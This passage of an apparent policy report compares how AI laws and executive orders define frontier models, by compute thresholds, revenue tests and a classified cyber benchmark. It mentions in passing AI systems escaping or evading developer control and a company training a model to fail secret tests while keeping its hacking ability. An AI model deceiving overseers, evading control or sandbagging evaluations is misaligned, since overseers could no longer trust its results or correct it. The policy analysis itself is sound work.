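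Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question. The Center for Data Innovation argues that this makes training compute a poor measure of them, since two models with the same abilities may face different rules. Given an hour, a model may solve a problem that it could not solve in a minute, but its training compute is the same in both cases. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their scores. It listed both as probably above 10^25 FLOP because of the models they were likely built on and the hardware OpenAI had.

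### How many models a fixed line covers

The number of models above a fixed threshold is growing, although some capable models fall below it. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU with officially reported training compute of 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2, and thought perhaps several others had reached that level. Epoch AI's list from about a year later has 33 models. Part of the increase comes from a more thorough search, since the list includes models released before July 2024, such as Claude 3 Opus.

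No model reached the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP until xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). To project how many models will follow, the report first estimates the largest training run of each future year from likely spending, the price of computing power and the length of the run. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

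The results depend heavily on investment. In the middle scenario, the most expensive computing cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Spending levels off at $30 billion in the low scenario and reaches about $1 trillion in the high one.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | Models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
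| Low | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Middle | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| High | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

The projection covers only "notable" models, such as those that advance the state of the art or attract many citations. Epoch AI also counts each pre-training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because R1 was built from V3. A regulator that counted every version separately would have a longer list. The scenarios date from May 2025. GPT-5 was later evidence that a leading company might choose a smaller training run, which is a reason to take the low scenario seriously.

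Training compute is growing because companies are spending more and because each dollar buys more computing. The amount of computing per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years for AI chips, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. At that rate, a training run that costs $70 million would cost about $19 million four years later. Cheaper chips let more organisations train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but they do not make that model more dangerous.

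The Center for Data Innovation considers the growth in the number of covered models a fault, because lawmakers meant to cover a handful and will end up covering a couple of hundred. This objection is strong if the law was meant to burden very few companies, though one company may account for many of the models. It is weaker if the aim was to watch every model with a certain level of ability, because a regulator has more reason to watch models that could each help someone make a weapon if there are 200 of them than if there are two.

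### A line that moves with the largest model

A relative threshold rises with the largest training run. For example, a rule might cover every model trained with more than a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, 11 models released in 2030 would meet this test (last column of the table), while the total above the fixed threshold would have reached 235. The figures aren't quite comparable, since the first covers a single year and the second is cumulative, but the relative group grows much more slowly, at about 11% a year. Its size is uncertain, ranging from 3 to 56 models across the scenarios.

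Epoch AI uses a simpler relative rule in its database, where a "frontier model" is one that was among the top five by training compute when it came out. This keeps the group small however many companies compete, but it can separate two nearly identical models if one ranks fifth and the other sixth.

A relative threshold can move abruptly, as it would have with Grok-3. On Epoch AI's estimates, the largest earlier model was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 and would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, would have gone from well above the threshold to below it because another company trained a larger model. Only six of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate would have passed the new threshold.

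A legislature could keep older models covered by comparing each one only with those available when it was released, as Epoch AI does. Companies could still struggle to predict whether a new model would be covered. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2025 would have expected the rule to cover it, but a month later the rule would not have. If a company kept its largest run secret, nobody else could work out the threshold.

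The largest model is not necessarily the best. Epoch AI points out that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most of its leading rivals but did not clearly outperform the best of them. A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it still ranks models by compute, which is an imperfect guide to ability. Heim and Koessler, who discuss both the tenfold rule and one tied to the largest run, would let regulators adjust any automatic formula as they learned more about which models are risky.

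### The survey of experts

Specialists disagree more about compute thresholds than about other kinds of threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts in September and October 2024. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD's AI policy group, invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were other AI researchers. Participants rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

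The statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute divided participants more than any other. Its average score was 0.28, which the paper treats as neither agreement nor disagreement. Participants agreed much more firmly, at 1.20, that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. Thresholds based on capability scored 1.13 and those based on risk 1.07.

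Respondents moderately favoured using compute to find systems that need further scrutiny, the role that Heim and Koessler propose, with an average score of 0.68. People working in the private sector leaned slightly against it, averaging −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Schuett and colleagues do not establish why. Private companies would bear the cost of the extra scrutiny, but their staff may also know more about getting good results from less compute.

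The survey is a limited guide to expert opinion because only 116 people finished it and none of its questions covered whether thresholds were a good idea. It also took place just as reasoning models were appearing, so most answers probably reflect the period when pre-training accounted for nearly all the compute.

A parallel public consultation drew 45 participants, of whom 26 wanted compute thresholds to work alongside other kinds of threshold, three thought them sufficient alone and four strongly opposed them. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey gave most support, at 0.97, to having the company carry out additional risk assessments when a model passes a compute threshold. Notifying an independent public body scored 0.79, and notifying the government scored 0.65.

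## How laws define a frontier model

Most laws on frontier AI combine a compute threshold with another test, which may concern the model, such as what it can do, or the company behind it, such as how much money it makes. A law covers more models than the threshold alone would if a model can qualify by passing either test, and fewer if it has to pass both.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order twice defined the term "dual-use foundation model", so called because such a model has both civilian and military uses.

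The broad definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes in full, covered foundation models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting flaws in software, and escaping human control through deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do these things. It still qualified if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse to help design a pathogen.

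Anderljung and colleagues had given similar examples in July but wanted to include any model that could turn out to have such abilities. The order's broad definition required the ability to exist already or to be easy to add. It also set a minimum size, which excluded a model with eight billion parameters, however dangerous.

No company could be sure how officials would read words like "high levels of performance". The order's reporting duties used a simpler definition. The order told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and supplied figures to use until then. These covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23. Because the limit counted both integer (whole-number) and floating-point operations, a company could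 not stay under it by changing the kind of arithmetic its chips did.

A model could meet one of the two definitions but not the other. A company had to report a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but not a dangerous one trained with 5 × 10^25, although only the dangerous one met the broad definition. The compute threshold for biological models, a thousandth of the general one, also covered narrow AI that the broad definition excluded. It would probably not have covered the drug-discovery system that proposed thousands of toxic molecules, because that system designed chemicals rather than genes or proteins.

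President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, no released model passed 10^26 operations until Grok-3 the following month, so the general threshold never covered a model the public could use. The threshold still affected companies planning a model above it, because the order required reports from any company "demonstrating an intent to develop" one.

### The EU AI Act

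The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties, such as assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents, fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in" the most advanced general-purpose models.

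The UK's wording for the Bletchley summit was "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The EU settled its similar text after the summit, but the similarity does not prove that the EU borrowed from the UK. Shevlane and colleagues had already compared models with "the most capable existing models" in May 2023, and the UK government said its own definition built on other people's.

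The EU definition uses "recorded" where the UK's used "present in", which suggests that someone must have measured or documented a capability before it counts. On that reading, a secret model doesn't set the standard for other models until its results become known, and abilities that no tester has yet brought out don't count either. This addresses two of the uncertainties in the UK's wording. The EU definition also leaves out "today's". Since the article gives no date and the law will apply for years, the best reading is that the standard moves as the most advanced models improve.

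The Act requires officials to evaluate these capabilities with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. Like the UK's definition, it does not specify which tests count or how close a model must come to the most advanced models to "match" them.

Officials can avoid most of that work by looking at training compute. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model above that threshold therefore belongs to the group unless its provider shows otherwise.

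The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays classified as having systemic risk.

This procedure matters most for ageing models. The definition becomes harder to meet as the best models improve, but the threshold for the presumption stays at 10^25 FLOP until someone changes it. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 might be far behind the leaders by the end of 2026, yet the law would still presume that it matched them. Under the Act, the provider has to argue that the model poses no systemic risk, rather than that it has fallen behind. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk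 specific to high-impact capabilities, so showing that the model no longer has those capabilities may be enough.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider seven criteria listed in an annex, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. One criterion, the model's impact on the European market, counts as met when at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and only for new reasons.

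A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore falls under the EU's rules unless the presumption is rebutted, but models below that threshold can also be covered. Under the American order's temporary figures, a model was covered if and only if it crossed 10^26 FLOP. The EU's approach can cover a distilled model that took little compute to train but performs like the model it was distilled from, because the Commission can designate it. However, officials first have to notice the model, and its developer cannot know before training whether they will.

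### "Or" and "and" in California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, which proposed to regulate "covered models", changed the word joining the conditions in its definition from "or" to "and" over the summer of 2024. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it met either of two conditions. The first was training with more than 10^26 operations. The second was training with enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024".

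The second condition accounted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose that in 2028 a company needed only 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that would have taken 10^26 in 2024. The model would fall below the compute threshold, but the May draft would still cover it.

By naming a year, the draft fixed its standard at the level of 2024, whereas the word "today's" in the UK's definition leaves open whether the standard changes over time. But if Epoch AI's estimates are right, nobody released a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A company would have had to estimate from smaller models how well such a model would have scored, then compare its own model with that estimate.

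Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the capability test. It covered models whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

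The new cost test had little effect at first. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* judged that 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million, in which case the test excluded no models. At the lower price that Heim and Koessler assumed, about $70 million, it excluded models trained with up to roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The effect would have grown as computing became cheaper. If the price kept halving every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy more than 5 × 10^26 operations four years later, and the test would exclude every model trained with fewer.

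The May draft was meant to cover powerful models even if they had been trained with relatively little compute, whereas the final bill was meant to avoid burdening developers whose large training runs had become cheap. A university that spent $30 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had duties under the May draft but none under the final bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This objection applied less to the May draft, because its capability test would have covered some smaller models, though not those that specialised in one area and had weak general scores.

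### California, New York and Illinois

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure. The new law mainly requires companies to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents, so wrongly covering a model does less harm than it would have under SB 1047. It took effect at the start of 2026.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with no cost or capability test. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a model built only for biology does not qualify. The law also omits the executive order's lower threshold for biological sequences.

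The law also counts compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, an online legal database. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. The model would not qualify if the law counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024.

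A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model. The definition depends on how much computing power the company "has used, or intends to use", which also seems to exclude people who adapt someone else's model. If a start-up downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more, the model is above the threshold, but the start-up itself has used a tiny fraction of the total.

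Under SB 53, a developer's revenue affects its duties but not whether its model counts as a frontier model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to publish basic information when it releases a new frontier model, but only large ones have to publish a full safety framework.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, one of the choices California faces at this early stage is which companies the law should cover.

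New York's legislature passed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It resembled the final SB 1047. To count as a frontier model, a model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The main duties applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models.

The first RAISE Act also had a rule for distillation, which the other American laws discussed here lack. A model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. This avoids having to decide how much of the teacher model's compute to add to the student's. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the general threshold. But the rule misses the many useful student models that cost far less than $5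 million, and a developer might not admit whose outputs it had used.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in 2026. The amended law follows California's pattern and defines large developers by their revenue instead of their spending. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois copied much of the same pattern in Senate Bill 315. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that all three states define a frontier model by the figure of 10^26 and apply a revenue test only to large developers. Illinois also requires those developers to have independent audits. SB 315 was then awaiting the governor's signature, but *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American think tank AEI, lists it as enacted by October.

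Utah's HB 286 also followed this pattern, setting thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for its heaviest duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

States have hardly differed in how they define frontier models. A company that has worked out whether its model passes 10^26 operations in California has answered most of the question for New York and Illinois too. Technology companies often complain that each state will write different rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a debate in Washington, the head of an industry association worried that states could adopt conflicting definitions of AI products.

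### Two proposals in Congress

The U.S. federal government has no equivalent law, although members of Congress have proposed two definitions since June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft on 4 June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They never introduced it as a bill in that form.

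The draft defines a frontier model almost as California does, with the same compute threshold, which also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a company that trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year, and a large one only if they had more than $500 million. The $50 million minimum excludes some companies entirely, whereas the three states would have given them lighter duties.

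A revenue floor makes sense for a start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model, particularly because the draft omits California's wording on how much compute the company itself has used. The floor is harder to justify for a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale, which could spend billions of dollars on one of the world's most capable models and owe no duties as a frontier developer.

Seven weeks later, the sponsors turned the frontier part of their draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The *FRONTIER Act* keeps the definition of a frontier model the same in substance but drops the revenue floor for ordinary frontier developers. Any organisation that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and notify the government of serious incidents.

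Above that level, the FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending, each totaled over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the government. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also let a licensed outside body assess whether its precautions are adequate.

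The effect of these tests depends on the kind of company. Suppose each of the three companies below has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Company, with its AI spending over three years | SB 53 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue; $3 billion | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| Start-up with revenue of $30 million a year; $2 billion | Frontier developer | Not covered | Large developer |
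| Retailer with revenue of $20 billion a year; $400 million | Large developer | Large developer | Frontier developer |

The retailer shows why the sponsors may have added a spending test. Its revenue comes from groceries and doesn't indicate how serious its AI work is. The start-up shows the advantage of a low revenue threshold, since an AI company may spend heavily for years before its sales catch up. But the laboratory in the first row avoids the higher tiers however much it spends, because it doesn't meet the revenue requirement.

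A model's danger does not affect whether the FRONTIER Act covers it, but strongly affects how the bill treats it once covered. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model helping someone make weapons or evading its developer's control. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

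The Secretary can use that power only on models that meet the compute threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not count as a frontier model, even if it could help someone start an epidemic, which is the kind of danger the bill describes. The executive order's broad definition would have covered the same model if it was large enough.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's legislation-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors have been rewriting it since. The main change concerns *preemption*, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports.

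On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the bill that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the bill does. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the July version, a state would have had great difficulty covering models above 10^25 operations. Under the new one, it could argue that a lower threshold is more protective, though someone would have to decide whether the wording supports that argument.

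Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress.

### Who can change the threshold

The American export controls of the 1990s identified supercomputers by their speed, a definition that went out of date. The Clinton administration had to keep revising the speed threshold to avoid harming the American computer industry. Later the unit of measurement, millions of theoretical operations per second, also became useless, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

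Changing the number in a threshold could account for faster computers, but it could not help if the unit of measurement was useless. AI thresholds could have the same problem. Officials can adjust a compute threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. But if a new kind of system reached the frontier with very little training compute, no training compute threshold would distinguish it from thousands of ordinary models.

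The European Commission can address both problems by raising or lowering the 10^25 figure and by adding benchmarks and other indicators as technology develops. Biden's order similarly let the Department of Commerce choose the whole set of technical conditions. The final SB 1047 was less flexible. From 2027 a state agency could have set new compute figures, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost test, which was part of the statute.

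Under SB 53, California's legislature decides whether to update the definitions, and the state's Department of Technology must make a recommendation each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The June 2026 draft in Congress has a similar arrangement. From 2028, the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI, would make yearly recommendations. Such recommendations can be written quickly, but a legislature may ignore them.

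The FRONTIER Act lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the figures for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and choose the level that best separates developers who present catastrophic risk from those who don't, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware.

These instructions are hard to follow because the Under Secretary can only raise the threshold. Cheaper hardware may justify a higher threshold, but better algorithms may call for a lower one. If an Under Secretary concluded that models at 3 × 10^25 had become dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. This restriction does protect companies from an official who might gradually extend the rules to everyone.

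Even an agency with a wider power would be slow. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This takes between several months and several years. For important rules, a White House review usually adds several more months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule against selling certain AI chips to China. The FRONTIER Act requires the usual procedure for changes to its thresholds and adds a delay of at least 180 days.

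American courts have also become less willing to let agencies fill gaps in definitions. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a law on "small electric motors" covered motors of between a quarter of a horsepower and three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than one horsepower was not small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so under the rules at the time it had to accept that reading.

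In 2024 the Supreme Court ended that obligation in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court hearing the same dispute today would decide for itself what "small" means, unless it found that Congress had given the department the power to define it. If a federal law covered "frontier models" without giving an agency clear authority to set the figure, companies could challenge any figure it chose. The capability test in the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have been an obvious target for such challenges if it had been in a federal law, because someone would have had to work out each year how much compute now equalled 10^26 operations in 2024.

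Congress can avoid this problem by stating plainly who may change what, as the FRONTIER Act does. Deciding how much power to delegate is difficult. An agency that may adjust only a compute figure cannot switch to a capability test when compute is no longer a useful measure. But if the agency may redefine the whole category, unelected officials gain control over which companies face the rules. A court might also strike down a surprising use of that power under the *major questions doctrine*, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

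### The definitions compared

The table shows each text's criteria for models and developers, and its status in early December 2026. All compute figures are totals for training.

| Text | Which models qualify | Financial test for the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, broad definition | Foundation models with tens of billions of parameters or more **and** a dangerous ability | None | Revoked January 2025 |
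| Executive Order 14110, reporting duties | Over 10^26 operations, **or** over 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced (presumed above 10^25 FLOP), **or** that the Commission designates | None | In force |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, **or** similar performance to such a model in 2024 | None | Replaced by the final version |
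| SB 1047, final version | Over 10^26 operations **and** a cost of over $100 million; also some fine-tuned versions | None beyond the cost of the model | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York), 2025 version | Over 10^26 operations **and** a cost of over $100 million, **or** distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Amended in 2026 |
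| RAISE Act, amended | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Revenue test for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Revenue test for the heavier duties | Enacted 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $50 million for any duties, over $500 million for the heavier ones | Discussion draft |
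| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | None for basic duties; revenue **and** AI spending for the two higher tiers | In committee; under revision |

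## Measured capability as the test

A capability test measures what a model can do, which a regulator can only estimate from training compute. Under an *absolute* test, a model qualifies as frontier if it can do a specified dangerous thing, such as break into a well-defended computer network. Under a *relative* test, it qualifies if it performs about as well as the best models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

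### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

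This is an absolute test of one kind of ability. The order does not mention training compute, compare models with one another or require a model to be general-purpose. Read literally, it could cover a program that only breaks into computers, but not the world's best general-purpose model if that model was poor at hacking. Biden's order also counted help with biological weapons and the ability to escape human control. Under Trump's order, a model that could help a novice make a pathogen does not qualify unless it is also good at cyberattacks.

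The developer of a covered model has no new legal duties. Under a voluntary framework, the developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and help them choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The access period comes before the release to those partners, so it may end well before the public release. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence.

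Trump had declined to sign a very similar order less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned it would stifle innovation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was to cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

Early access makes sense for models with cyber abilities because a model that can help attackers find security flaws can also help defenders find them and possibly fix them first. The category therefore includes useful tools as well as dangerous ones, and the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered frontier models where appropriate.

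### Did the government finish and use the benchmark?

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that a White House official said two days later that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The official was referring to the procedure for working with companies, not the benchmark that decides which models are covered. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework was unclassified but unpublished. These reports therefore don't show whether the agencies finished the benchmark on time.

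The framework also seems to define a covered frontier model differently from the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, which relied on people briefed on White House meetings that day, reports that the framework describes such a model as closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. "State-of-the-art" adds a relative test that the order lacks, and "national security risks" could include much more than hacking. The framework does not clearly define either phrase.

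Capability cannot explain why the framework leaves out open models, since publishing a model's weights does not make it worse at hacking. A review before release is arguably more valuable for an open model, because the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards. But open models had strong supporters. Staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive advocates open models, took part in the meetings, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

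The definition was no clearer a month later. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) summed up the government's message to companies building a new frontier model as "you know what I mean".

The government had begun reviewing models before it had a framework. In June, at the administration's request, OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra.

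A developer can use the review process to find out whether its model qualifies as a covered frontier model, so a review of Astra does not prove that the NSA designated it as one. These cases show that officials examined leading models, but not that they used a finished benchmark to select them.

### A secret threshold

Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Keeping some of the benchmark secret also makes it harder for a company to train its model to fail the exact tasks while retaining most of its hacking ability.

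The drawback of this test is that a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered. It can ask, but officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, so a company may have spent most of its budget before it learns the result. By contrast, a company can usually calculate before training whether a model will pass 10^26 operations.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, according to Constantin, while firms that the White House did not invite to the August meetings knew little about it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern in the industry that these firms might therefore not volunteer for review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition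 from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the document.

Uncertainty matters less when a review is voluntary, since a company that guesses wrong breaks no law. But Davis Wright Tremaine questioned whether officials might use the review period to win concessions from developers, and pointed out that they could widen or narrow the review's scope without telling the public. This concern became more than theoretical in June, when Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive from Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models. With a published standard, outsiders could at least have checked whether the government was treating similar models alike.

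Another problem is that the NSA checks its own work. The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model passes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. It objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes, and proposes giving a role to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would provide an independent check without making the test public, although it would take extra time.

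The government could also keep the individual tasks secret but publish a description of the ability it is worried about. A developer would then know what kind of model the government wanted to see, even without knowing its own model's exact score in advance. AI companies already publish such descriptions.

### Companies' own thresholds

Companies use capability thresholds to decide which precautions a model needs. These thresholds are separate from the definition of frontier AI, as they are in the Seoul commitments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes them as specific abilities that could make a model's risks unacceptable unless the developer took precautions. Its example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

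According to the Forum, most developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds because the alternatives are either less relevant or harder to apply. Training compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold is more relevant, because it limits the probability and size of the harm itself, but harder to apply. Aviation regulators can set a maximum chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable data, and their models may fail in new ways. Testing whether a model can do something is easier than estimating how often someone will use it to cause a disaster, but it leaves out much of what determines the harm, such as who can use the model and for what.

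Some companies start with the harm instead. Meta's framework, which the Forum cites, specifies outcomes that the company considers intolerable and describes how someone might use a model to cause them. Testers then examine whether the model would uniquely enable any of those plans. It would not if a search engine would help the attacker just as much. This approach takes some account of the world outside the model, though testers could overlook a plan that nobody thought of.

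OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber ability is a published example of an absolute test. A model can reach it in either of two ways. The first is to find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems, "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit attacks through a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack against well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

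This is much more informative than "national security risks", but OpenAI must still decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they have to be. A model that needs help once in every 50 attacks is nearly as dangerous as one that never needs it, but it does not strictly meet the requirement to work without human intervention.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below "Critical". In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. After further tests it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

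According to the announcement, Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person "guiding each step". This wording is slightly weaker than "without human intervention", since a person might still help with a few steps. It may be just a plainer summary of the same threshold, but much can depend on a few words when the company that wrote the test also applies it.

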